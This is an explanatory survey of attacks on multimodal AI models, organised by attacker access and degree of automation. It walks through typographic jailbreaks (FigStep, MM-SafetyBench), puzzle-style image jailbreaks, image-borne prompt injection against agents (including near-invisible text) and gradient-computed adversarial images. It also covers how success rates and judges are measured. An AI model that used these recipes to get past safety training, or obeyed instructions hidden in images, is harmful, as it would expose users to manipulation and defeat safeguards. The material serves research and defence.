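# Attacks on multimodal AI models, classified by attacker access and degree of automation

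## Multimodal models, attacker access and degrees of automation

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, sound or video as input. A user can give it a photograph and ask what is in it, or give it a recording and ask for a translation. An attacker can only use text against a text-only model. Each additional kind of input gives the attacker another means of attack, and images can contain changes too faint for a person to notice.

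Attacks on trained models differ in how much of the model the attacker can see and in whether the attacker devises an input by hand or uses a program to search for one. Together, these two factors determine who can carry out an attack. For example, keeping a model's weights secret stops attackers who need to compute with them, but not those who make an image by hand in a paint program and submit it through a user account.

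### How a model handles a picture

Developers usually build a multimodal model out of parts that already exist. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the common design. An image encoder, often the publicly available CLIP, turns the picture into vectors. A connector then maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the user's question. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the same sequence for any number of inputs:

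$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Here $X_i$ is one input (such as the picture or the question), $E_i$ is the encoder for that kind of input, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ combines the encoded inputs, and $g$ produces the output $Y$. Sound and video go through the same steps with their own encoders.

The language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Given a photograph of a cat and asked which animal it shows, the model might assign a probability of 0.97 to "cat" and 0.01 to "dog". An attacker who wants the answer "dog" has to raise its probability. Every step from the pixels to the logits is arithmetic, so anyone with the model's weights can calculate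 the gradient, which describes how making each pixel slightly brighter would change the probability of "dog".

Ye and colleagues give two reasons why images suit attackers. First, text is discrete, so an attacker can only swap one token for another, whereas an image has many pixel values that are close to continuous and can be changed in very small steps. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, resize their test images to 224 by 224 pixels, which still leaves 150,528 colour values to adjust. Second, developers commonly freeze the image encoder while they fine-tune the connector and the language model, so the language model's safety training does not change the encoder.

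Images were the easier route for attacking safety-trained models, but never the only one. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) recounts how, in 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that computed images succeeded against these models where the text-search methods of the day mostly failed. Within months, Zou and colleagues had a text search that worked.

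### Three goals

An attacker may simply want a false description. The user's request is harmless, the model breaks no rule, and the answer is wrong. Jain and colleagues call these integrity attacks. They come in an untargeted form, where any wrong answer will do, and a targeted form, where the attacker has picked the wrong answer in advance. Making a model call a cat a dog is targeted. With $x$ for the photograph, $F$ for the model and $\delta$ for the perturbation (the change to the pixels), the attacker's problem is

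$$\min_{\delta} \; L\big(F(x+\delta), \text{“dog”}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model's output is close to "dog". The constraint stops any colour value from changing by more than $\epsilon$, which keeps the picture looking like a cat. Without it, the attacker could simply replace the photograph with one of a dog.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training should make it refuse. In an image-based jailbreak, the image may contain the forbidden part of the request, or it may be a pattern that makes refusal less likely whatever the accompanying text asks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in data, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The person who jailbreaks a model is normally its user, whereas a prompt injection harms the user. Shayegani and colleagues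 give the example of a seller who plants text or images on a product page so that a shopper's AI assistant recommends the product. The potential harm is greater when the model can operate tools. Jain and colleagues cite work in which altered images caused a model to call sensitive tools, such as a calendar, that the user's request had not mentioned.

One attack can serve several goals, and Jain and colleagues classify attacks by the main one. Of the 65 works they tabulate, 20 cover attacks meant to produce false output, 21 cover jailbreaks, 14 cover control of the model's behaviour and 11 cover poisoning (one work counts twice). In poisoning, the attacker slips doctored examples into the training data so that the model later misbehaves, often only when a particular trigger appears. Poisoning falls outside a classification of attacks on finished models because the attacker acts earlier and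 needs access to the model's data or fine-tuning. The evidence is also lopsided, since 58 of the 65 works involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

### Levels of access

Ye and colleagues define access by listing what the attacker knows. Write $x$ for inputs, $y$ for outputs, $\mathcal{A}_\theta$ for the model's architecture, $\theta$ for its parameters (the weights) and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ for gradients. Then

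$$\mathcal{K}_W = \{x, y, \theta, \mathcal{A}_\theta, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\}, \qquad \mathcal{K}_G = \{x, y, \mathcal{A}_\theta\}, \qquad \mathcal{K}_B = \{(x, f_\theta(x))\}$$

for white-box, gray-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has everything. The list is slightly redundant, since whoever holds the architecture and the parameters can compute gradients, including the gradient with respect to the picture that an attack on a finished model needs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in this position. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read what comes back, as any customer of a closed commercial model does.

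Definitions of the middle level, gray-box access, differ. *SoK* (2025) and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) call access gray-box when the attacker can read token log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) includes both access to logits and limited retraining of the model on a small amount of poisoned data. Shayegani and colleagues mention an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, or who knows the weights from before fine-tuning. For Jain and colleagues, gray-box access can mean having one component of the model, such as the image encoder.

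Gray-box access can mean access to a model's log-probabilities or to its image encoder. With log-probabilities, an attacker can tell whether the last attempt came closer to succeeding than the one before, but gets no gradient. With the encoder, the attacker can compute an exact gradient, but only for the first stage of the pipeline, and can't see what the language model then does. A success rate "under gray-box access" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of access the attacker had. For multimodal models, the term is clearest when it means partial access, where the attacker knows or holds some of the system, typically its image encoder.

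Even the formal definition fits this case badly. $\mathcal{K}_G$ contains no parameters, yet attackers whom Ye and colleagues classify as gray-box use CLIP's weights to compute their images. When the target contains the same encoder, these attackers know part of $\theta$. That helps explain why Shayegani and colleagues classify one such attack as black-box instead.

Access always refers to the target model. An attacker who cannot see inside a commercial model can still download other models as surrogates, compute an image using their full gradients, and send it to the commercial model in the hope that the attack transfers. Li and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who query the target many times to estimate its gradient and those who rely on transfer and need no queries until the image is ready.

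### Degrees of automation

The division into manual and systematic attacks comes from the 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues. Its chapter on multimodal attacks covers manual attacks first, then systematic ones, which it divides into white-box and black-box. Manual attacks also came first historically. Soon after ChatGPT came out, people were posting handmade jailbreaks on blogs and social media. Researchers collected them, studied why they worked, and then wrote programs that produced new ones. Image attacks developed in the same way. The survey's manual examples include an experiment by Greshake and colleagues, who placed the word "dog" at random spots on a picture of a cat and found that LLaVA, an open model of the time, sometimes called the animal a dog. Its systematic examples are images and recordings that a program has optimised, which are harder for a person to spot than visible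 text.

This two-way division still works as a rough classification, but "systematic" covers only optimised attacks, so a program that applies a person's fixed trick a thousand times fits neither category. The number of methods has also grown since 2023. A finer scale has five steps.

An ad hoc attack is one that a person devises by trial and judgement. It needs no special access, but *LASH* (2026) notes that each request takes fresh effort. In a scripted attack, a person devises the procedure once and a program applies it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) calls scripted text attacks template-based and cites as an example a method that rewrites any request as a code-completion task.

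The remaining steps all involve search. Random search generates many variants and keeps those that score well. Best-of-N, a well-known text method, makes random character-level changes to a request, collects the replies, and selects the one that a judge rates most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran it for up to 10,000 trials per request. Gradient search is more efficient because the gradient indicates which changes are worth trying. For text, GCG uses the gradient to choose token substitutions in a suffix that makes an affirmative reply more likely. For images, gradient search can adjust every pixel at once. The last step is search by another AI model. In PAIR, an attacking language model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a judge's verdict, and rewrites the prompt accordingly. TAP, which *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes, develops several lines of attack as branches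 and prunes the weak ones.

The degrees of automation do not rank attacks by strength, because which attack is more dangerous depends on what the attacker can access. Gradient search needs the target model's weights, while an attacking model needs only a conversation with its target.

The word "automated" covers both automatic production and optimisation, which are worth distinguishing. *LASH* lists four families of automated black-box attack on text models, one of which consists of transformations that re-encode or restructure a request. Many of those transformations are scripts. A program that prints "dog" on ten thousand photographs is fully automatic, but its last picture is no better than its first because it doesn't use the model's replies to change its method. An optimised attack has a stated objective, a score for each attempt, and a rule for how the score affects what the program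 keeps or tries next. A person working by hand also learns from replies, but lacks the explicit objective and can't keep trying for as long as a machine can. Training a model to recognise one method may be enough to stop a script, whereas an optimised attack can search again for an input that works on the patched model.

A single attack can combine several degrees of automation. HADES, one of the methods in the survey by Ye and colleagues, uses a script to move the harmful words of a request into the picture as printed text. It then adds an image generated from a prompt that a language model has refined over several rounds, and attaches another image computed by gradient search.

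The harmless goal of getting "dog" for a cat shows how the two axes combine.

| Way of finding the input | Access to the target | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Black-box | A person types "dog" onto the photograph, reads the reply, and moves or enlarges the word until the answer changes. |
| Scripted | Black-box | A program prints "dog" in the same corner of every cat picture in a folder and sends them all off. |
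| Random search | Black-box | A program makes thousands of slightly altered copies and keeps the ones that draw the answer "dog". |
| Gradient search | White-box | A program computes how each pixel affects the probability of "dog" and adjusts all the pixels, over and over. |
| Gradient search | Partial | A program adjusts the pixels until the image encoder's vectors for the cat resemble its vectors for a dog. |
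| Gradient search on a surrogate | Black-box | A program computes the picture on models the attacker holds, and the attacker then sends it to the target. |
| Search by another AI model | Black-box | A second model proposes a change to the picture or the question, receives the target's reply, and proposes a better one. |

### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having reached the attacker's goal. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. If the attacker wants the model to falsely report a dog, a program can check whether the reply contains "dog". Li and colleagues report a similar keyword-matching score alongside a score from a GPT model. A careless rule can still miscount, since "a cat, with no dog in sight" also contains the keyword.

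Jailbreaks are much harder to judge, because a list of phrases can't establish whether a reply complies with a harmful request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports an early test on 100 pairs of prompts and responses, which three experts labelled with 95% agreement. GPT-4 matched the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time. But *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 human labels covering five attack methods and four open-weight models, found that four automated judges performed close to chance. One judge did slightly worse than chance on one model's replies to one of the attacks.

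The two results conflict less than they seem to, because people in the larger study labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left the doubtful cases, so "a coin flip" does not describe a judge's accuracy over everything a model writes. But reported success rates are based on the flagged replies, so the finding still undermines those rates.

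Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out what judge errors do to the number. Let $\alpha$ be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

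In one example, an attack actually succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on both, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The figures imply that the judge catches 76% of real successes on the first model and 90% on the second, and wrongly counts 16% and 30% of failures as successes. A reader would conclude that the second model is less safe, but the measured rates differ only because the judge makes different errors on the two models' replies.

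A success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that published rates usually give the share of requests broken, and that some papers count a request as broken if any one of many tries succeeded. A request that works on 1% of tries will work at least once in 392 tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, about 0.98. They chose 392 because an earlier paper had allowed its own method 392 replies per request and a rival method only one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. When they sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with sampling set to be highly random, 83% got through at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, under a different judge. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and its refusal rates are out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model that samples its replies.

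An automated attack that tries thousands of variants and stops when the judge marks one as a success gives the judge thousands of chances to be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that human labellers confirm. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it. GCG-REINFORCE, a variant of GCG, includes the judge's verdict in its objective, so its search can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. These tests used only text, but an image attack that searches against an automated judge faces the same risk of false successes.

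## Text placed in a picture, by hand and by script

The simplest way to attack a model through its image input is to add text to the picture. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or gradients, and anyone who looks at the picture can usually see the text. People first added the text by hand, and two years later researchers were writing programs that did it for hundreds of requests.

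### Written labels and CLIP

The first target was CLIP, the image encoder that many multimodal models contain. OpenAI published it in 2021 as a system in its own right, with one encoder for pictures and another for text. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing the picture's vector with the vector for each label on a list. With $E_I$ and $E_T$ for the two encoders, $t_k$ for the text of label $k$ and $s$ for a scaling constant, the probability of label $k$ for picture $x$ is

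$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s \cos(E_I(x), E_T(t_k))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s \cos(E_I(x), E_T(t_j))\big)}$$

CLIP is trained to place the vector for a photograph of a cat close to the vector for the label "cat". It also learned to recognize written words, so writing "dog" across the photograph moves the photograph's vector towards the vector for "dog". If the letters are large enough, CLIP can classify the photograph as "dog".

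Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) called these inputs typographic attacks in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. In a note on the paper, the blogger Hasnain picked out its most striking example, in which CLIP recognises an apple correctly but takes it for an iPod once someone writes "iPod" on it.

The group came to the attack while studying CLIP's neurons, the individual units of the network. They had found that some neurons respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Their notes on who did what credit Alec Radford with first observing that CLIP was learning to read. He proposed the attacks after the group discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked on both CLIP's own classifications and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. *Multimodal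 Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), OpenAI's post announcing the work, linked the weakness to the neurons and reported that images of text could often control how strongly they fired.

The attack grew out of white-box study, although the notes attribute it to an observation about how CLIP classifies, not to the inspection of any one neuron. Carrying it out requires no white-box access. A person with pen and paper can do it to a system they know nothing about, so it is an ad hoc, black-box attack.

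Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations by hand, using the 1,000 labels of the ImageNet picture collection. They summed up CLIP's behaviour as "read first, look later". CLIP classified an apple marked "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. When they wrote "beetle", which was not on the label list, CLIP still labelled the picture "bee".

Some of their attempts failed. The word "bike" in small letters on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, while larger words did change it. On a crossword puzzle full of other words, the added label had to be dominant in size to change the answer. Black letters worked in one case where red ones did not. When they made the letters of a word out of spider webs, CLIP recognised the web but missed the word.

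Noever and Noever call their attacks white-box because CLIP is public and its design is known. But they computed nothing from its weights, so the label describes the access they had more than the method they used. Their examples show that CLIP can classify an object by the word written on it instead of by the object itself, but they chose single pictures to illustrate each effect and report no success rate.

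### From labels to conversations

CLIP has to pick a label from a list, but a multimodal model that answers in sentences can reply that the picture shows a cat with the word "dog" written on it. It was therefore an open question whether text placed in a picture would mislead these models too.

Greshake and colleagues' 2023 test of LLaVA with a labelled cat showed that a false label in a picture could corrupt the model's description, at least some of the time. The same year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Google Bard, a closed commercial service, would follow instructions written in a picture that a user had uploaded. The Bard test went further because an instruction can change what the model does next, whereas a false label only corrupts a description.

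Jain and colleagues group typographic attacks with prompt injection and jailbreaks, as attacks on the ability to follow instructions that makes these models useful. Developers can't easily remove that ability, because users want models to read receipts, road signs and error messages and act on them.

Written text in an image can attack a model only if the model can read it. Noever and Noever also tested ResNeXt, an image classifier that can't read. It classified a written word, with low confidence, as objects such as sunglasses, based on the shapes of the letters rather than the word's meaning. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, make the same point about text models. They call a small model "capability constrained" if it can't decode a disguised instruction, and consider it a waste of effort to test such a model with advanced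 encodings. As developers improve a model's reading of small, faint or handwritten text, attackers can use more kinds of writing, unless safety training improves too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues work for Microsoft, whose red team attacks the company's AI products before outsiders do. In one case study, they played a malicious user who could only send inputs to a vision-language model and read its replies. They asked for content that could help with illegal activities, first directly in text and then through instructions overlaid on an image. The model usually refused the direct request and often complied with the overlaid one, which they attributed to insufficient safety training. They don't name the model or report success rates, so their findings can't be compared with the measured results that follow. The case does come from professional product testers, though, and is one of those behind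 their advice to try simple techniques before more demanding ones.

### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) turns the written-text attack into a fixed procedure for jailbreaks. GPT-4 rewrites a forbidden question as the heading of a list, and a script prints it in black on a white background above a few empty numbered lines. The program then sends the picture to the target model with the same harmless text prompt each time, asking it to fill in the list. For 50 questions, the rewriting took 52 seconds and the drawing about one second.

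Gong and colleagues wrote SafeBench, a test set with 50 questions on each of ten forbidden topics. They ran all 500 questions on six open models from the LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT4 and CogVLM families. People read every reply, and a question counted as broken if any of five tries produced a prohibited answer. FigStep broke 82.5% of the questions on average, against 44.8% for the same questions in plain text.

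The increase varied widely between models. On the version of MiniGPT4 built on Llama 2, which had the strictest safety training of the group, the rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. On the version built on the laxer Vicuna-13B, it rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because there was little safety training to defeat. CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8.2% to 87%, but its low starting figure is misleading. Gong and colleagues noticed that it handled text-only questions badly and often replied that the image contained no such information. Without CogVLM, the two averages are about 52% and 82%.

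Allowing five tries also affects the success rate. On a sample of 50 questions, one try succeeded on 82% of them against LLaVA, but on at most 60% against the other two models examined closely. With five tries, the rates for those two rose to 90% and 82%.

To find out which part of the method made the attack effective, Gong and colleagues changed one element at a time while keeping the same 50 questions. They tested the 13B version of LLaVA-1.5, the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT4, and CogVLM.

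| What the model received | LLaVA | MiniGPT4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question as plain text | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All the words of the FigStep attack, as text | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| The FigStep picture with no text | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| The original question as a picture, with a request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| The full FigStep attack | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Putting a question into a picture was not enough by itself, and on LLaVA it worked worse than asking directly in text. Someone who tried only a screenshot of the question would have concluded that these models were well defended. The list format helped somewhat in plain text, at least on LLaVA and MiniGPT4, but success rates were high only when the researchers combined it with the picture.

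Gong and colleagues attribute the result to how developers assemble these models. Safety training taught the language model to recognise harmful requests in words, but the connector was trained only to convey what a picture means, not that a request is forbidden. They support this with a map of the models' internal vectors. In LLaVA and MiniGPT4, harmless and forbidden questions formed separate groups when presented as text but overlapped when presented as FigStep pictures. In CogVLM, the groups overlapped for every kind of input. The explanation therefore fits two of the three models, and Gong and colleagues guess that CogVLM differs because its visual and textual parts are too tightly joined.

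The attack also depended on the model's eyesight, as the argument about reading would predict. With two other versions of the picture, LLaVA's rate fell from 72% to 68% and 64%. MiniGPT4's fell from 72% to 46% and 22%. (These rates come from an automated judge, which was stricter than the human readers and gave FigStep 72% on LLaVA where they gave it 92%.)

### MM-SafetyBench

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a larger test on a similar idea in *MM-SafetyBench*. They had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions in 13 categories, pick out the key phrase in each, and rewrite the question to refer to the picture instead of using that phrase. To take a harmless example, "What do cats eat?" would become a question about what the animal in the picture eats. A program then made three pictures per question: one from an image generator, one with the phrase printed as text, and one with both. They ran the resulting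 5,040 pairs of pictures and questions on 12 open models and used GPT-4 to judge the responses.

Printed phrases raised the success rate far more than generated images did. On the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5, the average success rate was 41% for the plain question with no picture, 45% with a generated image, 72% with the printed phrase and 72% with both. The figures for the 13B version were nearly the same. Part of the difference may be that a model can read a printed phrase exactly but has to guess the missing phrase from a scene. On MiniGPT-4, the printed phrase raised the rate only from 36% to 47%.

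These averages understate the effect on LLaVA because they mix two kinds of question. Five of the 13 categories concern political matters or legal, financial and medical advice, where Liu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if the model neither declined nor added a disclaimer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 88% of these questions even without a picture, so an attack could add little. In the other eight categories, which cover plainly harmful requests such as fraud and malware, the average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11% without a picture to 55% with the printed phrase.

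Liu and colleagues found that some models scored low on this test because they misread the printed phrase, or described the picture when the question asked for something else. These replies counted as failed attacks because they contained nothing harmful. To distinguish such failures from safe behavior, the researchers also measured how often each model explicitly refused. A model that was both capable and safe would have a low attack success rate and a high refusal rate, but none of the 12 did. Better reading ability might have made any of the weak readers easier to attack.

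### Automated but not optimised

FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are scripted attacks, and two formulas show what separates them from optimised ones. Write $q$ for a request, $F$ for the target model and $S$ for a score that measures how close a reply comes to the attacker's goal. A script computes

$$x_{\text{adv}} = T(q),$$

where $T$ is the fixed recipe. An optimised attack looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x} \; S\big(F(x), q\big).$$

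The target $F$ appears only in the second formula. For a given heading, FigStep would produce the same picture whether the target was LLaVA, GPT-4V or any other model. It uses GPT-4 to reword the question, but GPT-4 receives none of the target's replies. The five tries don't adapt to the target either, since they all send the same input and rely on randomness in the replies.

Gong and colleagues did the search themselves, before their program ran. They thought of the list format, compared it with the alternatives and kept what worked, and their program then repeated that format. When a script like this fails on a new model, the failure shows only that this recipe no longer works there. A small change by hand may make it work again, as it did when Gong and colleagues met a filter.

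They also tried an intermediate form, in which GPT-4 wrote ten rewordings of the accompanying text and the program tried them all. On 150 questions that the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT4 had always refused in plain text, this raised the success rate from 82% to 100% for illegal activity and from 38% to 76% for hate speech. The program begins to resemble a random search, except that it doesn't use one result to decide what to try next.

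### Countermeasures and their measured effect

Developers can scan a picture for text before the model sees it. OpenAI said it had given GPT-4V such a tool, which reads the text and checks it for harmful content. FigStep succeeded on 34% of 50 questions with GPT-4V, compared with 18% when the questions were asked in plain text. Its success rate was much higher on the open models. Gong and colleagues attribute the lower rate on GPT-4V to the tool, but they could not see inside the service, and better safety training would have had the same effect.

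The researchers then cut the picture into several pieces, so that no piece held a complete harmful word, and asked the model to put them together. The success rate on GPT-4V rose to 70%. On GPT-4o, a later model, plain text succeeded on 28% of the questions, ordinary FigStep on 48% and the cut-up version on 62%. With only 50 questions, each counts for two percentage points, so gaps of around 14 points on GPT-4o are less certain than the jump on GPT-4V.

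The researchers built their own filter, which was better at finding text than at recognizing it as harmful. Free text-recognition software found the text in 89% of FigStep's pictures. But when the researchers gave the extracted text to Llama 2, it flagged only 40% as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. The test set may explain some of the shortfall, since three of its ten topics are requests for expert advice, and the heading of a list about personal finance doesn't look harmful.

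Other defences warn the model without changing the picture, blur the text, or check the reply. The table shows their effect on 2023 models. The system prompt is the instruction a developer puts before every conversation.

| Countermeasure | Tested by | Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | Gong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92% | 92% |
| Warning in the system prompt | Gong and colleagues | MiniGPT4 | 90% | 80% |
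| Warning in the system prompt | Gong and colleagues | CogVLM | 82% | 64% |
| Random noise over the picture | Gong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92% | 92% |
| Random noise over the picture | Gong and colleagues | MiniGPT4 | 90% | 86% |
| Random noise over the picture | Gong and colleagues | CogVLM | 82% | 76% |
| Warning just before the question | Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72% | 17% |
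| Separate detector that checks the reply | Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72% | 26% |

Two groups gave LLaVA-1.5 a written warning. One saw no change in the attack success rate, and the other saw it fall by three quarters. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Gong and colleagues put their warning in the system prompt, far from the request, and used the larger version of the model. They also counted an attack on a question as successful if any of five tries worked, which makes a partial defence look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues put their warning directly in front of the question. Their picture also held only a phrase, so the accompanying text still included an open request to do something with it, whereas FigStep's text is an innocuous-looking request to complete a list. Nobody has separated these factors on the same questions, so for now each result supports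 a claim only about the particular attack tested.

The warning worked best where the harm was obvious. It cut the rate from 77% to 5% for illegal activity, but the rate was still 34% for legal advice and 47% for government decisions. The warning also helped less with the other models Liu and colleagues tried, which they attribute to those models' weaker understanding of instructions. So the ability to understand instructions makes a model vulnerable to written commands but also lets it follow a warning about them.

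Adding noise was almost no help against large, high-contrast letters, and it caused the three models to answer between one and two fewer of 30 ordinary picture questions correctly. Liu and colleagues tested their warning only on questions that a model should decline, so they didn't measure how many harmless requests it would cause a model to refuse.

### Newer models

All the rates so far come from models of 2023 and 2024, which have since been replaced. They are evidence of how the attack works, but a poor guide to how often it succeeds today. Microsoft's case study is more recent and consistent with these results, but it includes no numbers.

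*GAMBIT* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the next generation of models. It treats FigStep as earlier work and compares its own attack with later methods, so its results concern attacks through text and pictures in general, not FigStep's specific method. The attack starts with a picture from HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests with images that contain the key word. A program cuts the picture into a grid, shuffles the squares, and blanks out the key word in the accompanying question. The text then describes a contest in which the model must solve the puzzle to catch up with a rival.

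The attack's reported success rates are 86% on GPT-4o, 91% on QvQ-Max and 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On GPT-4o, the best earlier method tested for comparison reached 57%. The attack counted as successful on a request if any of five tries drew a reply that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe. When the standard version failed, a second AI model also rewrote the prompt for up to five rounds, so these figures do not measure a script alone.

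The scripted part did contribute, since cutting the picture into just four squares raised the success rate against GPT-4o on self-harm questions by 13 percentage points. Sixteen squares generally worked best. With 64, the models often failed to put the picture back together and the attack became less effective, so this attack, too, depends on the model's ability. The version of FigStep in pieces similarly relied on a filter that processed only fragments and a model that could assemble them, and newer models can assemble more.

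Hu and colleagues suggest that a long puzzle takes up capacity the model would otherwise use to check for harm, but they offer this as a conceptual picture and don't measure that capacity. A simpler possibility is that the fragments and the blank hide the request until the model is deep in the task. Either would explain why the extra reasoning steps failed to protect these models.

Benchmarks have also changed. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models and labelled each item for the severity of the harm and for how well the text and the image each conceal it. They score the basic reliability of a model's replies separately from their risk, which addresses the problem Liu and colleagues had with models that looked safe because they had misunderstood the input. They also compare each model's reasoning with its final answer. A success rate based only on the answer would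 miss harmful material in the reasoning.

### Written instructions aimed at agents

In a jailbreak, the attacker controls both the picture and the accompanying text. Gong and colleagues call the relation between the two symbiotic, since FigStep uses the text to direct the model to do what the picture describes. In a prompt injection, the user writes the text and somebody else supplies the picture, so the two compete in what Gong and colleagues call a "power struggle". FigStep's success rates therefore don't carry over to injections, where an attack succeeds only if the model follows the attacker's words over the user's honest request.

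Agents, models that operate software for a user, give an attacker many more places to put text. An agent that browses the web by taking screenshots receives the user's own document, a stranger's comment and an advertisement as parts of one picture, all processed by the same image encoder. If a seller's product photo contains a line addressed to AI assistants, nothing in the pixels marks it as less authoritative than the rest of the page.

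Text-based assistants already have this problem, which Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute to language models' difficulty in telling a system's instructions from a user's data. In one operation, Microsoft's red team used hand-written injections to discover an application's internal functions and make it write a script that called them. The team then ran the script to extract private user data. Putting these text injections in an image would hide them from any filter that examines only the text of a page.

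An image can also hide instructions from the user. In a variant of FigStep, Gong and colleagues printed the words in a colour almost identical to the background. The models still read them, and the success rate, as scored by an automated judge, fell only from 72% to 64% on LLaVA, from 72% to 68% on MiniGPT4 and from 64% to 52% on CogVLM. On GPT-4V it rose from 34% to 52%, perhaps because the tool that reads text in images did not detect the faint words. An attacker can make such an image by changing one setting in a drawing program, whereas other faint changes have to be computed from a model's gradients.

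However, those pictures contained only the attacker's words, in large type. A screenshot is full of other text, and Noever and Noever's crossword puzzle suggests that a planted line might have to stand out to have an effect, which would make it easier for the user to notice. CLIP's behavior in 2021 is also weak evidence for how a current agent would behave, since today's models read small print far better.

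Filters for harmful content are also badly suited to this threat. A jailbreak has to convey a forbidden request in some form, which a filter can look for, but an injected instruction can use entirely harmless wording. A photograph might contain an instruction for an assistant to report the cat as a dog, or to choose the more expensive of two products. Neither instruction contains a word that a moderation tool would flag.

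## Images computed with full access to the model

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate the pixel values of an image that makes the model likely to give an answer the attacker chose. The image does not need printed words, which work only on a model that can read them. To a person, it may look like an ordinary photograph or coloured noise.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, were among the first to attack multimodal chat models with images computed using full access to the model. They wanted to know whether safety training holds up against someone who searches for the worst possible input instead of just asking.

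### A chosen opening as the objective

Carlini and colleagues tried to make models produce toxic language, which they defined as a reply containing a particular offensive phrase. A program can't easily follow a gradient towards that goal, because the phrase might appear anywhere and the model would have to write the whole reply, token by token, before the program could check it. They therefore aimed to raise the probability that the reply opens with the chosen words, which is easier to calculate. They found that a model that starts with harmful text usually continues in the same way.

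Suppose the attacker has a photograph $x$ of a cat, expects the question $q$, "Which animal is this?", and wants the reply to open with "This is a dog". Call the tokens of that opening $t_1$ to $t_m$. The loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(t_j \mid x, q, t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

Each term is small when the model gives the wanted token a high probability. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.01 at the fourth position, that term is 4.6, but if the probability is 0.9, the term is 0.1.

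Conditioning on the tokens to the right of the bar is called teacher forcing. To calculate the term for "dog", the program feeds the model "This is a" as if the model had written those words, although on its own it might have begun with "A cat". One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all four tokens. The model doesn't choose any words along the way, so the calculation has no jumps that would block a gradient.

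When the attacker uses the finished image, the model has to produce the target opening without being given any of its words. It will do so if each target token is the most probable one after those before it and the model always picks the most probable token, as Carlini and colleagues set their models to do.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The search method, projected gradient descent, is older than multimodal chat models. Researchers had long used it to fool image classifiers. For the cat, it goes as follows:

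1. Start with the photograph.
2. Run the picture and the question through the model, with the target opening supplied, and calculate $L$.
3. Work backwards through the language model, the connector and the image encoder to find how $L$ would change if each colour value were slightly higher.
4. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that lowers $L$.
5. Project the picture back into the permitted range. Any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original goes back to the limit.
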